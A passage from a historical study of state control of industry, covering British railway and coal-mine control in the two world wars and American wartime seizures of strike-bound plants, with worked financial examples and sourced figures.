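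Repairs fell behind because railway workshops were making guns and shells. The committee had warned the government in October 1914 that this work would displace maintenance and that the companies would eventually claim for it. The companies set money aside for the overdue repairs, but costs then doubled, so £1 million saved at the start of the war paid for only half the work it would have covered then.

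### The claims and the Railways Act 1921

In 1916 the government promised to continue the guarantee for two years after the war. This became expensive once the military traffic had gone. For 1920–21 the Ministry of Transport, created in 1919, asked Parliament for £22 million and then for another £21 million, which a minister blamed on a sudden trade slump and overdue maintenance (Hansard, 1921).

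A committee under Lord Colwyn examined the agreements and reported in February 1921. According to The Spectator (1921), the committee called their lack of precision "lamentable" and put the state's maximum liability at £150 million. *Railways During the War*, a press cable in Papers Past, breaks the claims down into about £90 million for deferred maintenance, £40 million for abnormal wear and tear, and the remainder apparently for stores. The committee wanted to disallow any maintenance beyond the amount the companies had carried out in 1913. One MP objected that the minister had chosen the committee himself and asked for an impartial tribunal.

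Colwyn's committee also thought that the companies had benefited more than expected from government control, whereas Tarran concludes that the state benefited. Tarran compares the wartime payments with the value of the traffic the government sent, while the committee criticised amendments that had favoured the companies and a period of control that had gone on too long. Both conclusions could be right, because the government may have had cheap transport until 1918 and an expensive guarantee afterwards.

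Sir Eric Geddes, the first Minister of Transport, settled with the companies in May 1921 for £60 million, or £51 million after income tax. The pre-tax sum was 40 per cent of Colwyn's maximum. The payment covered the whole industry and ended the companies' claims to compensation under the 1871 Act, so the government avoided the years of separate negotiations that followed American decontrol.

Geddes made the settlement part of the Railways Act 1921, which merged about 120 companies into four: the Southern, the Great Western, the London Midland and Scottish, and the London and North Eastern. Each received some weak lines along with profitable ones. The mergers were finished by the end of 1923, whereas the similar mergers Congress had hoped for in the United States never happened. A Railway Rates Tribunal was to set charges that would earn the four companies a "standard revenue" of £51.4 million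 a year, roughly what the railways had earned in 1913. The owners' wartime guarantee had also been based on 1913, but the Treasury no longer made up any shortfall.

The four companies never reached the target. They earned £45.0 million in 1929, their best year after the new charges took effect, £26.4 million in 1932, in the depression, and £29.0 million in 1938. Competition from lorries caused much of the trouble. Railways charged high rates for valuable goods and low ones for coal and minerals, whatever each cost to carry. A road haulier who charged by cost could undercut them on the valuable goods and leave them the coal. The railways also had to publish their rates and treat customers alike, so they could not easily cut a price to keep one trader's business. In November 1938 they asked the government for the same freedom over charges that other carriers had, but war broke out before the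 government acted.

### The agreements of 1940 and 1941

The government took control again on 1 September 1939, two days before it declared war, through a Railway Control Order under emergency powers. The order covered the four companies, some minor lines and the London Passenger Transport Board, a public body that ran London's buses and underground trains. A new Railway Executive Committee told the companies to "carry on as usual". Its members were again the companies' chief managers, led by a retired railway manager, Sir Ralph Wedgwood.

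Officials and companies had been arguing about payment since 1937. The companies wanted the standard revenue of the 1921 Act, and the Ministry refused because they had never earned that much and would profit from the war. They reached a compromise in February 1940. The railways pooled their revenue and expenses, and the government guaranteed the owners about £40 million a year from the pool. It based this amount on average earnings in 1935–1937 for the four companies and on the latest year for London. The owners also kept everything the pool earned between £40 million and £43.5 million, and half of anything between £43.5 million and £56 million. The government paid for its own traffic this time, and the companies could ask for higher charges when their costs rose.

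Ministers argued that a share in the profits would encourage efficiency. Opposition MPs and *The Economist* replied that the profits would come from the war, since petrol rationing was forcing traffic off the roads and onto the railways. Savage also doubts the ministers' argument, because a company that could pass higher costs on to customers had little reason to keep them down. The incentive also rewarded managers for accepting as much traffic as possible, which suited the government only while the railways had room for it. Once the lines were full, a manager had to choose between earning more for his company and turning freight away, as his duty on the committee required.

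The railways ran short of capacity in the first winter of the Second World War. When snow stopped coal trains in early 1940, the Mines Department obtained priority for all coal from mid-February to the end of March. Coal made up about two-thirds of freight tonnage and moved slowly, so giving it priority delayed almost everything else. Cables for use against magnetic mines took four days to arrive instead of two. Congestion was far worse in the winter of 1940–41, when air raids disrupted the lines and ships switched to western ports.

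Charges rose by 10 per cent in May 1940 and by December stood about 17 per cent above their pre-war level. In April 1941 the Treasury announced a policy of holding prices down, which conflicted with the companies' right to seek further increases. Ministers decided to replace the shared profits with a fixed payment. The companies asked for about £47.5 million a year, the government offered £41 million, and in August the companies accepted £43 million, backdated to January. Savage notes that they accepted after a warning that the government might otherwise impose terms. Including the minor lines, the final figure was £43.5 million. The government also replaced Wedgwood with Sir Alan Anderson, who became both chairman of the committee and Controller of Railways inside the Ministry.

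### What the state kept

The pool earned far more than the owners received in every remaining year of the war.

| Year | Net revenue of the pool | Fixed payment to owners | Surplus kept by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | £65.1 million | £43.5 million | £21.7 million |
| 1942 | £89.1 million | £43.5 million | £45.7 million |
| 1943 | £105.6 million | £43.5 million | £62.1 million |
| 1944 | £90.3 million | £43.5 million | £46.8 million |
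| 1945 | £62.5 million | £43.5 million | £19.1 million |

(These are Savage's figures except for the 1944 surplus. His book prints a number £1 million lower, but the one the transport minister gave in Hansard (1945) agrees with the arithmetic.)

Accepting the fixed payment cost the owners about £31 million, not £195 million. The 1940 agreement would have capped their share at £49.75 million a year, which they would have received once the pool reached £56 million. The pool passed that level in all five years, so the owners received a little over £6 million a year less than they would have under that agreement. The rest of the surplus would have gone to the Treasury anyway. This estimate leaves out differences in how the two agreements treated war damage.

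Much of the surplus was also the government's own money. The War Office and other departments paid the railways to carry troops and munitions, and the railways' profit on this traffic came back to the Treasury. Savage calls these sums transfer payments. In the First World War the government had sent this traffic free of charge, and no surplus appeared in the accounts.

When war traffic declined, the railways earned less than the fixed payment the state owed their owners. The state's net gain from September 1939 to December 1947 was £124.5 million, according to Hansard (1951). It must therefore have lost about £71 million in 1946 and 1947, assuming it received nothing from the pool before 1941. The owners were due almost £87 million for those two years, so the railways can have earned only about £16 million. The government had approved no general increase in charges between December 1940 and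 the end of the war, while railway wages kept rising.

### Track and rolling stock in 1945

The railways carried the wartime traffic with little more equipment than they had in 1939.

| | Around the start of the war | 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Freight, million ton-miles | 16,266 | 22,023 |
| Passenger travel, million passenger-miles | 18,993 | 35,248 |
| Staff | 588,500 | 622,400 |
| Locomotives | 19,500 | 20,300 |
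| Wagons | 1,269,200 | 1,289,000 |
| Wagons under or awaiting repair | 44,600 | 124,300 |
| Passenger coaches fit for use | 40,600 | 35,500 |

The traffic figures in the left-hand column are for 1938, and the number of wagons under repair is for the end of 1940. In the summer of 1945 almost a fifth of the locomotives were also out of service. Track renewals had fallen to about 70 per cent of the pre-war rate. The companies had replaced 2,692 coaches a year between 1935 and 1939 but only 405 a year between 1940 and 1945. At the earlier rate they would have replaced almost 14,000 more during the war, about a quarter of the fleet.

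Both wartime agreements provided for these arrears in advance. Each year the railways charged the pool a standard sum for maintenance, based on their prewar spending and adjusted for changed conditions. Whatever they could not spend went into trust funds for use after the war. If a company charged £10 million for maintenance but could carry out only £7 million of work, the other £3 million went into its fund before anyone calculated the surplus. This protected the owners from a dispute like the one they had with the government in 1921.

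The funds did nothing for the track, because the railways were short of steel, timber and skilled workers rather than money. The government had moved much of the locomotive workshops' capacity to munitions. Savage questions whether this was wise, given how scarce locomotives were by the end of 1942. In 1944 a senior transport official warned against "progressive starvation" of the railways. Raw materials remained scarce after the war. In its report for 1953, the British Transport Commission, the railways' new public owner, wrote that the railways had barely made good the wartime arrears.

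The government did pay for some new lines and yards. The companies had shelved several projects before the war because peacetime traffic did not quite justify them, and they put many of these forward once the war began. The government became less willing to build as the end of the war approached. In March 1944 the London and North Eastern proposed extra sidings at Colwick in Nottinghamshire, where a busy junction was holding up coal from new opencast mines. The Ministry expected the war to end soon and refused in August, because the work would take eleven months and cost about £45,000. In early 1945 the district was losing some 11,000 tons of coal a month for lack of transport, even after the winter weather had passed. Savage thinks the refusal was short-sighted, but he concedes that a shortage of locomotives and wagons might have held up the coal anyway.

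### Wartime wear and pre-war weakness

Critics of wartime control can cite the repair figures, while those who blame earlier policy can cite the railways' decades of financial trouble. According to Tarran, costs were already growing faster than revenue before 1914, and new capital was becoming expensive. The 1921 Act then gave the companies a revenue target that depended on their old monopoly, just as lorries were ending it. By 1939 much of their equipment was old, their yards were badly laid out for modern traffic, and their wagons were smaller than those abroad. They relied on a £26.5 million Treasury-guaranteed loan for their main programme of improvements in the late 1930s.

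The companies' pre-war weakness explains their finances better than it explains the state of their property in 1945. Savage, who worked from ministry files rather than the companies' own, judged the railways of 1939 an efficient system that compared well with others in Europe. They were then replacing coaches at more than six times the wartime rate. Their pre-war finances do not explain why the number of wagons out of service nearly tripled in five years.

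But most of this damage came from the war economy, not from government operation. Independent railways would have had to compete for the same rationed steel and labour, and might have received no more of either. The owners might have pressed harder for repairs if their income had depended on them. However, the pooled system used its equipment more fully than four competing companies could have, which moved more traffic but wore the equipment out faster.

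### From control to public ownership

Wartime officials considered nationalising the railways more than once. In 1940 the Ministry of Transport discussed a public corporation, and in 1941 ministers looked at public ownership as an alternative to the revised agreement but thought the transfer would take too long during the war. The War Cabinet also had to decide whether to announce that the railways would stay unified after the war. Supporters thought an announcement would make the managers cooperate, while others feared it would unsettle the staff. The War Cabinet made no announcement and left the question open.

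The Labour Party won the 1945 general election and nationalised the railways under the Transport Act 1947. The government kept control under its emergency powers until the end of 1947, a total of eight years and four months, so the owners never got their railways back.

Allen's dissertation, *The Southern Railway and the influence of the Second World War*, goes too far in arguing that state planning triumphed entirely because of the war. An Act of 1844 had already allowed the government to buy newer lines, a power it never used, and a royal commission was studying the railways' relationship with the state when war interrupted it in 1914. London's transport had been in public hands since 1933. Still, the Second World War showed that the railways could work as one system, and it left any owner with heavy repairs and little income to pay for them.

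The government also controlled other transport businesses during the war. It returned the road hauliers it controlled to their owners in 1946 and then nationalised many of them under the 1947 Act, but it gave up control of coastal shipping soon after the war and left it in private hands.

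## British coal mines, 1916–1921

The British government took control of the South Wales coal mines on 1 December 1916 and of the country's other coal mines on 1 March 1917, according to Hansard (1934). It gave up control of them all on 31 March 1921. A lockout then kept the pits idle until July, whereas railway control ended that year with a cash settlement and a planned merger.

### A wage dispute in the Navy's coalfield

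By 1916 the government already limited the pithead price of coal, regulated exports and could order collieries to supply some customers first. It took control of the mines because of a labour dispute. South Wales was the main source of coal for the Navy and British merchant ships. In July 1915 about 200,000 miners there went on strike, although the government had made the strike illegal. *Labour in the Coal-Mining Industry (1914–1921)* (Cole, 1923) describes how ministers, who could hardly prosecute so many men, conceded most of the strikers' demands within a week.

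In November 1916 the South Wales miners asked for a 15 per cent wage rise and the owners for a 10 per cent cut. Wages depended mainly on the selling price of coal, so the miners demanded a joint audit of the owners' books. The owners would accept only an independent auditor. On 29 November, with a strike about to begin, the government took over the coalfield under the Defence of the Realm Act, the main emergency law of the war. It then granted the 15 per cent rise. Cole thinks the miners probably had a good case, because the owners' profits were very high and other coalfields had raised wages without serious trouble. He concedes that the government needed the coal too badly to risk a stoppage.

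The miners objected only that control did not cover the whole country. David Lloyd George, who became Prime Minister in December, soon extended it. The Colliery Guardian (1917) reported that he put Guy Calthrop, a railway manager, in charge as Coal Controller.

Calthrop decided where coal went and how much customers paid. In July 1917 he introduced a plan to shorten rail journeys by supplying customers from nearby pits, and in September he fixed retail prices. Colliery companies needed his approval to pay dividends. He and government ministers also negotiated wage increases nationally, which the owners had always refused to do. The owners continued to manage the pits. A minister told Parliament that the government did not generally intend to interfere in management, though the owners would be responsible to it for safe and efficient working (Hansard, 1917).

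### Guaranteed profits and the pool

The owners' representatives signed a financial agreement in July 1917. Some owners rejected it on legal advice, so Parliament gave it the force of law in February 1918. The agreement gave each colliery a standard profit, usually its average for the best two of three pre-war years or the best four of six. These were unusually good years. The mines minister, William Bridgeman, told Parliament that the standards totalled £22 million a year, whereas the industry's average annual profit from 1909 to 1913 had been £13 million (Hansard, 1920).

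The state took 80 per cent of any profit above the standard through its excess profits duty. Under the coal agreement, another 15 per cent went into a pool and the owner kept 5 per cent. The Controller used the pool to bring poorer collieries' profits up to their standard and to pay for his department. If a colliery produced less coal than before the war, he reduced its guarantee, but by a smaller proportion than its output had fallen.

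Suppose two collieries each have a standard profit of £100,000. One earns £200,000 and the other £40,000, and then each finds a way to cut its costs by £10,000.

| | Colliery earns | Excess profits duty | Pool | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich colliery | £200,000 | £80,000 | pays in £15,000 | £105,000 |
| Rich colliery, lower costs | £210,000 | £88,000 | pays in £16,500 | £105,500 |
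| Poor colliery | £40,000 | none | pays out £60,000 | £100,000 |
| Poor colliery, lower costs | £50,000 | none | pays out £50,000 | £100,000 |

The rich owner gains £500 from the £10,000 saving and the poor owner gains nothing. Without coal control, the rich owner would still have paid the duty and kept only £2,000, so his weak incentive came mostly from wartime taxation. The poor owner would have kept the full £10,000. Control therefore weakened the incentive most at the pits with the greatest need to cut costs.

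Investment in a new shaft worked differently, because a colliery's standard rose when its owner added capital. The government's estimates for 1919–20 included an allowance for companies of 12 per cent on new capital. If the rich owner spends £50,000 on a shaft, his standard rises by £6,000. He keeps an extra £6,200 a year if the shaft adds £10,000 to annual profits, and an extra £5,700 if it adds nothing. He has little reason to care whether the shaft is a good one, but he recovers only about a quarter of its cost in two years of control. The poor owner may get nothing during control, since the official summary of the 1918 Act mentions no allowance for new capital at collieries that drew on the pool. An Act of 1920 extended the allowance to those collieries.

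The 1920 Act also changed how owners shared profits, because export prices had risen far above home prices and the old agreement would have enriched the collieries nearest the ports. From April 1919 the government put the whole industry's profits into one pool. It guaranteed the owners nine-tenths of their combined standard in most circumstances, and allowed them the full standard plus a tenth of any surplus if the pool was large enough. Bridgeman said the share in the surplus would encourage economy. But a colliery that saved £10,000 would add at most £1,000 to the owners' share, which it would split with the rest of the industry.

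Owners could also move profits out of the scheme, because it did not cover their coke ovens or steelworks. Vernon Hartshorn, a miners' leader and MP, complained that they were selling 24.5 million tons of coal a year to their own works below the cost of production. If the poor colliery in the example sold 10,000 tons to its owner's steelworks at five shillings (a quarter of a pound) a ton below the usual price, the steelworks would gain £2,500 and the pool would make up the colliery's loss.

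### Wages, output and investment

The government raised miners' pay by 1s 6d a day in September 1917 and by the same amount in July 1918. Average annual earnings per worker, including boys, rose 106 per cent, from £82 before the war to £169 at the end of 1918, while the cost of living rose by about 120 per cent. Every adult received the same increases, so the lowest paid gained most proportionally. The miners gave evidence that the men who cut the coal had gained only 78 per cent.

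Coal output fell from a record 287 million tons in 1913 to about 229 million in 1919. Output per worker was roughly 270 tons in 1913. Bridgeman said in Hansard (1921) that the industry employed more men in 1920 than before the war, which implies fewer than 220 tons each, a fall of at least a fifth. Part of this fall came from shorter hours, because in 1919 Parliament cut the legal underground shift from eight hours to seven, or by about 12 per cent counting the time spent lowering and raising the men. The army had also taken many experienced miners, and some of their replacements were new to the work.

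Bridgeman also blamed control for a "general slackness". He thought the miners had held back because they expected nationalisation, and the owners because they expected higher profits after decontrol. He was arguing for decontrol at the time, but output did respond to incentives. After a strike in October 1920, the government tied part of the miners' pay to production, and output rose to a rate of 260 million tons a year while the mines were still under control and the men were still working seven-hour shifts.

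There is much less evidence on investment. Official estimates for 1919–20 assumed that the industry's capital had grown by £30 million. Hartshorn asked who had subscribed the money and where the new development was, and complained that the accounts did not explain the increase. The figure therefore cannot show how much owners spent on shafts or coal-cutting machinery, or whether the pits became more mechanised.

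Even the industry's profits were disputed. In early 1920 the miners' leaders estimated a surplus of £70 million, while the government's accountant reported £6.8 million for a different 12-month period. Government control eventually led to regular publication of costs and profits, which Bridgeman thought might be its only lasting benefit.

### The Sankey Commission

In early 1919 the Miners' Federation, the main union, demanded a 30 per cent wage rise, a six-hour day and nationalisation. Its members voted almost six to one to strike. Lloyd George persuaded the Federation to wait for a royal commission under a judge, Sir John Sankey. The Federation chose or approved six of the other 12 members: three of its own leaders and three economic writers who supported its case. The rest were three coal-owners and three businessmen nominated by the government.

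The commission heard evidence for less than three weeks before it published three interim reports on 20 March.

| Signed by | Wage increase | Underground shift | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' side (six members) | 30 per cent | Six hours | Nationalise in principle |
| Coal-owners (three) | 1s 6d a day | Seven hours | No recommendation |
| Sankey and the businessmen (four) | 2s a day | Seven hours, perhaps six later | Replace the existing system by nationalisation or some form of unification |

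The government promised to carry out Sankey's report "in the spirit and in the letter", and the miners called off their strike.

At the hearings, the miners' side attacked the owners' methods and their profits, which had reached £37.8 million in 1916. Sir Leo Chiozza Money, an economic writer, estimated that better distribution could save at least three shillings a ton. Much of the cost came from merchants and privately owned railway wagons, so the saving did not necessarily require nationalising the pits. The Federation also wanted workers to share in management and submitted a draft law providing for this.

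In June the commission issued four final reports. All 13 members wanted the state to own the coal in the ground, for which collieries paid royalties to landowners. They split seven to six in favour of nationalising the collieries, according to *Britain's Coal Supply*, a newspaper summary. This gave Sankey the deciding vote. According to *The Spectator*, he thought that output could not improve while owners and miners distrusted each other, and that the miners would probably work better for the state. But he wanted to keep civil servants and the Treasury out of management.

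The coal-owners and two of the businessmen replied that political interference would ruin the industry. According to The Spectator (1919), they argued that nationalisation would not make coal cheaper, raise output or prevent strikes. They proposed joint committees of owners and miners instead.

In August 1919, Lloyd George refused to nationalise the mines. He argued that Sankey had recommended nationalisation only because he expected it to improve labour relations, that recent disputes had disproved this expectation, and that the miners had rejected Sankey's plan to hold an inquiry before any strike (Hansard, 1919). The miners' rejection of the inquiry plan was a fair objection, but strikes at privately owned pits were poor evidence of how miners would behave under public ownership. The government did accept state ownership of the coal itself and promised to reorganise the industry.

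### Decontrol and the lockout

Coal exports, excluding fuel for ships, had fallen from 73 million tons in 1913 to 35 million in 1919 and 24 million in 1920. High prices hid the damage at first. Hartshorn calculated from the accountant's report that exports earned almost 60 shillings a ton in 1919–20. But by early 1921 American coal was underselling British coal in Scandinavia, and Australian coal was competing with Welsh coal in the Mediterranean, according to an MP from Cardiff in The Spectator (1921). The industry lost £5 million in January 1921.

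The law allowed financial control to continue until 31 August 1921. Bridgeman asked Parliament to end it on 31 March, when the wage agreement that had settled the October strike expired. About £16.5 million remained in the pool, enough to cover a little over three months of losses at January's rate, not counting payments to the owners. Keeping control until August would have cost the Treasury at least £5 million a month, or £25 million in total. An MP quoted in Hansard's *Coal Mines Bill* put the Treasury's total payments over four years of control at £40 million. Stephen Walsh, a miners' MP, called ending control early a breach of faith and asked for time to negotiate. The House of Commons approved the early end by 277 votes to 72.

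The end of control was hardest on the weaker coalfields. If the poor colliery in the earlier example employed 1,000 men for 250 days a year, the two-shilling daily increase that Sankey recommended would add £25,000 to its annual wage bill. The pool covered this cost under control, but the owner had to pay it after 31 March. Walsh said that by January only one small area of the country was covering its costs.

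The owners offered new wages district by district, with deep cuts in the poorest ones. The miners wanted to keep national wage terms and a national pool to pay for them. When they refused the offer, the owners locked them out. The railway and transport unions first agreed to strike in support, then withdrew on what the labour movement called Black Friday. The miners held out until July and lost most of their wartime gains, including a small guaranteed payment for days when the pit could not operate.

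### The market, control and the abrupt exit

The slump in the coal market best explains the timing of the crisis. In the seven quarters to December 1920, the pool covered the owners' full standard profits and had £16.5 million left over. A gradual decline in efficiency could not have turned that surplus into a loss of £5 million in a single month. Other British industries were also in a slump.

Government policy had helped lose the export markets. *In the House of Commons*, an article in a socialist journal, reports Major Barnes's argument that very high export prices had driven France to buy American coal, while the peace treaty added to the demand for German coal as reparations. Private owners would probably have charged high prices too. Bridgeman instead blamed low output and said the industry could have produced enough to keep its European customers.

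Control also left the industry with high costs. Wages per ton of coal sold rose from 6s 10d in 1913 to 30s 10d in January 1921. If they had risen only as fast as the cost of living, they would have been about 17 shillings. Lower output per worker and pay increases that the government granted to avoid strikes account for much of the difference. Private owners would have faced the same powerful union, and in 1919 they had proposed a seven-hour shift. But without a pool, they would have found it harder to pay the same increases at every pit.

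Cole calls the early decontrol the direct cause of the stoppage. Bridgeman replied that a delay until August would only have postponed serious bargaining. He may have been right that wages had to fall, but five more months would have allowed the cuts to come in stages. The pits stood idle for about three months. At February's rate of production, they would have produced roughly 50 million tons in that time, although the owners might not have been able to sell it all.

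The government had also failed to replace control with an effective system. Hartshorn had warned in February 1920 that wages and working conditions were now largely national, and that returning to private finance without a new arrangement would lead to disaster. Parliament passed a Mining Industry Act later that year, but the miners boycotted the Act's committees. In March 1921 the owners and miners agreed that wages should depend on what the industry could afford, but they disagreed about whether rich coalfields should continue to support poor ones.

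## American plants and mines seized during the Second World War

In the Second World War the US government usually took over one firm at a time, usually to end a labour dispute. In 1917 it had taken over an entire industry, and Congress then provided a payment formula and a fund for improvements. The officers who took over factories in the 1940s had no such programme. They mostly stayed for weeks or months and tried to change as little as possible.

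The War and Navy Departments carried out most of the seizures, according to *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948). The Department of the Interior took over coal mines, and the Department of Agriculture took over meat-processing plants. The Office of Defense Transportation ran seized bus and trucking companies, Great Lakes boats and facilities in New York Harbor. A few seizures covered many firms. In December 1943 President Roosevelt had the Army take possession of the country's railroads, according to *Toledo, P. & WRR v. Stover*, a lawsuit over one of them.

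Frankfurter's list of more than fifty labour seizures includes some directed at unions and others at employers. Workers had defied the government at North American Aviation, and the chairman had done so at Montgomery Ward.

The government's purpose also widened during the war. It seized North American in June 1941 because it needed aircraft. In November 1943 it seized tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that processed leather for handbags and other civilian goods, and three months later it took over textile mills in Fall River that made luxury articles. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959) explains that by then the government was protecting the authority of the National War Labor Board, which ruled on wartime labour disputes. John Ohly, a War Department labour official, wrote during the Salem seizure that "the government doesn't care about the production of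 these plants as such", and explained that it kept them running to enforce its policy that work must continue until a dispute was settled peacefully.

### From claimed powers to a statute

Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 let the President seize a plant whose owner refused to fill a government order or to put it ahead of other work. It did not obviously apply to North American, where workers had stopped production, and Roosevelt relied on his own constitutional powers instead. In another seizure order that year, he cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as Commander in Chief.

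In *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 steel case, Justice Frankfurter counted twelve seizures by Roosevelt before June 1943. Existing statutes covered three, and six others came after Congress had declared war. The remaining three, between June and December 1941, must be North American, the Federal Shipbuilding yard at Kearny, New Jersey, and Air Associates, a maker of aircraft parts. Fairchild and Grossman attribute the authority for the Air Associates seizure to the 1940 Act, so later accounts differ on its legal basis.

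Congress gave the President clearer authority in the War Labor Disputes Act of 25 June 1943, also called the Smith–Connally Act. Its sponsors were responding to some 1,200 strikes between December 1941 and the late summer of 1942, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Under section 3, the President could seize any plant, mine or facility that produced materials useful to the war. He first had to find that a labour disturbance had interrupted production, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort, and that only a seizure would keep the facility operating.

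The Act also required the government to keep the existing wages and conditions at a seized plant unless the War Labor Board changed them. It made strikes and slowdowns there illegal, although each worker could still resign. The government had to return the property within 60 days after production recovered, but in practice the seizing department decided when that had happened. For example, *Executive Order 9443* (Roosevelt, 1944), which covered a Montgomery Ward factory in Illinois, started the 60 days on the date the Secretary of War determined that efficiency was back to normal.

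In February 1944 Congress also authorized the President to seize a military supplier's plant if the supplier wilfully refused to sell at a price the government had set. The U.S. Supreme Court's steel decision lists this power, which was unrelated to strikes, among the seizure statutes.

### An Army seizure from order to return

Fairchild and Grossman describe the Army's procedure in detail, largely following Ohly's own history, *Industrialists in Olive Drab*.

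A seizure began when a company and a union could not settle a dispute. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt brought together labour and business leaders, who agreed that there should be no strikes or lockouts during the war. According to *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), a ruling by a federal court in Illinois, he then created the War Labor Board to decide disputes. The Board could not enforce its decisions, so if a union or company refused to comply, it referred the case to the President. It referred the case of S. A. Woods, a machinery and munitions company in Boston, on 18 August 1942, and Roosevelt ordered the seizure the next day.

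The standard order let a cabinet secretary take the plant and its assets, run it however he thought necessary, hire workers and sell the products. It usually also required him to leave the existing managers in charge as far as possible, but Roosevelt omitted this requirement when the managers had caused the dispute.

An officer then went to the plant and took possession. Colonel Roy M. Jones did so at Air Associates the morning after the order. In April 1944 Colonel Carroll Badeau took over the Ken-Rad company's Kentucky plants, which had about 5,000 workers, and the company sued him (*Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau*, 1944). Usually the visible signs of control were a flag, some placards and a few officials. A New Zealand newspaper, the Press (1941), reported violence at a struck American aircraft plant, presumably North American's, in June 1941. Most pickets, with placards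 welcoming the Army, made way for the troops, but a soldier bayoneted one man who refused to move.

The officer first had to establish what wages and working conditions applied on the day of the seizure, since he had to maintain them. If he was there to enforce a Board order, he also had to work out what the order meant, because the Board wrote its orders in general terms and expected the two sides to agree on the details. When a company refused to cooperate, the Army drew up the details itself and published them.

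Managers and unions each tried to use the Army against the other. Managers hoped to punish strike leaders and tighten discipline, while unions hoped to remove hostile supervisors and win concessions they had failed to get by bargaining. In some plants the Army therefore required managers to get its approval for any serious disciplinary action, though it usually dropped this rule after the first few days. Otherwise it left grievances to the company and referred requests for new terms to the War Labor Board.

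Before leaving, the officer responsible for labour was supposed to settle outstanding grievances, hand over any union dues the plant had collected and press both sides to sign a contract. Under War Department guidance, the Army was to leave at the end of a shift if it had been running the plant with government money, presumably to keep the payrolls separate, and during a shift if it had been using the company's money. Fairchild and Grossman admit that what officers could do sometimes fell far short of these plans.

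### Who kept the profits

In most wartime seizures the owners kept the profits and the government bore any losses, according to the labour economist Edwin Witte, whom Willcox and Landis cite. But when the government ran the Toledo, Peoria and Western Railroad because of a long labour dispute, it held the earnings and could make advances to the owner from them. In the *Pewee* case, four Supreme Court justices later proposed a rule less generous to owners than the usual wartime practice, under which the government would normally take both the profits and the losses.

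Letting owners keep the profits gave them a reason to prolong a dispute. Suppose a factory earns $100,000 a month, and its workers strike for a raise that would cost $20,000 a month. If the owner settles, he receives $80,000 a month. If the government seizes the factory and keeps wages the same, he receives $100,000 a month for as long as the government stays, and his workers lose the right to strike.

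Willcox and Landis, who favoured seizure as a last resort in peacetime, wanted the government to take the profits and pay the owner a rent. They cite a 1947 Virginia decision about a ferry company whose workers had gone on strike. The court held that the state owed the owner only the value of what he had lost, and that the strike had greatly reduced this value because he could not have run the ferries himself. If the rent in the factory example were $30,000 a month, the owner would gain $50,000 a month by settling.

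Rail unions raised the same problem in 1948, when President Truman seized the railroads under the 1916 clause that Wilson had used. Union leaders complained that the government had taken control of the employees, and said it should take control of the revenue too.

### The coal mines under their own managers

The coal seizures changed management least. In 1943 the Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes, ran the mines through operating managers he appointed, most of whom were the company officers already in charge. These officers kept their company positions while acting for the government, which McAdoo had forbidden on the railroads but Burleson had allowed at AT&T.

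Ickes had little choice, because the Interior Department could not have supplied managers for most of the country's coal mines. Token control also gave miners a reason to return to work without conceding to their employers, which was the government's main need. Willcox and Landis thought the symbols of government ownership worked together with patriotic appeals. They doubted that flags and placards alone would satisfy strikers in peacetime, who would see the same employers making money on the old terms.

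Disputes continued after the mines seized in May 1943 reopened. Roosevelt seized struck mines again on 1 November 1943 and 10 April 1945, and Truman did so on 22 May 1946. The Court of Claims lists these three later dates in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*. Strikers nearly always went back to work once the government took over. Witte found only one wartime exception, the anthracite miners in 1945.

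In 1946 the government also took over the bargaining. Julius Krug, who had succeeded Ickes, made an agreement with the miners' leader, John L. Lewis, while the government held the mines. This settled the immediate dispute more directly than the earlier seizures, but it meant that an official who would soon hand the mines back had agreed terms for their owners. Willcox and Landis argue that employers can seldom reverse a wage increase in a stable economy, so any rise the government grants becomes the minimum for later bargaining. (The British mine owners did reverse such increases in 1921, but only in a slump and after a three-month lockout.)

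Despite the agreement, the miners went on strike again in late 1946, while the government was still their employer. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the government's use of an injunction against them.

### Montgomery Ward and a hostile owner

Montgomery Ward sold goods by mail order and in department stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, objected to the War Labor Board and to seizure in general. Early in 1944 the company stopped dealing with its union in Chicago, saying that the union no longer represented most of the workers. The Board ordered the company to extend the old contract until the workers could vote. The company refused, and the workers went on strike.

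Secretary of War Henry Stimson begged Roosevelt not to make soldiers act as clerks, according to Lawfare. Roosevelt gave the job to the Department of Commerce, whose under secretary went to Avery's office on 26 April. A US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers later joined him. Avery shouted "To hell with the government!" at Attorney General Francis Biddle, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), and soldiers eventually carried Avery out of the building.

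The union won the vote, and the government left within two weeks. But the company still refused to renew the contract. It particularly objected to maintenance of membership, a rule that required union members to stay in the union while the contract lasted. In December the Board referred the dispute to Roosevelt again. The War Department argued that taking over a retailer would damage the Army's reputation and divert troops from combat, but Roosevelt assigned it the takeover because the Department of Commerce had already failed.

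The Army began taking over the disputed properties on 28 December 1944. Because the managers did not cooperate, it had to seize the company's records and dismiss store managers and senior supervisors. It also had to take over several properties that had no labour dispute, because the disputed ones could not operate without them. Officers spent much of their time checking that the remaining supervisors followed instructions. They also obtained an official ruling on whether the union could use company notice boards and gave the union wage information that Avery had withheld.

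The larger union demands had to wait for the courts. Biddle had argued that a stable civilian economy was essential to the war, but in early 1945 the district court ruled the seizure illegal, though it let the Army stay during the appeal. The Army did little to enforce the main Board orders for fear of harming its case, and the workers grew bitter about the delay. An appeals court reversed the ruling in June. By the time the Army left in October, most of the union's demands were in effect.

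Even with a complete takeover, the department therefore needed about ten months to impose the terms of a labour contract. It had reopened the Salem tanneries in two days, with the owners' help.

### New managers at Air Associates, S. A. Woods and Brewster

The government changed the management of Air Associates, in Bendix, New Jersey, but left its owners in place. The company had repeatedly challenged its workers' choice of union, and strikes had delayed deliveries. Threats to cancel its military contracts had no effect, and the Army Air Forces then found that no other supplier could replace it quickly.

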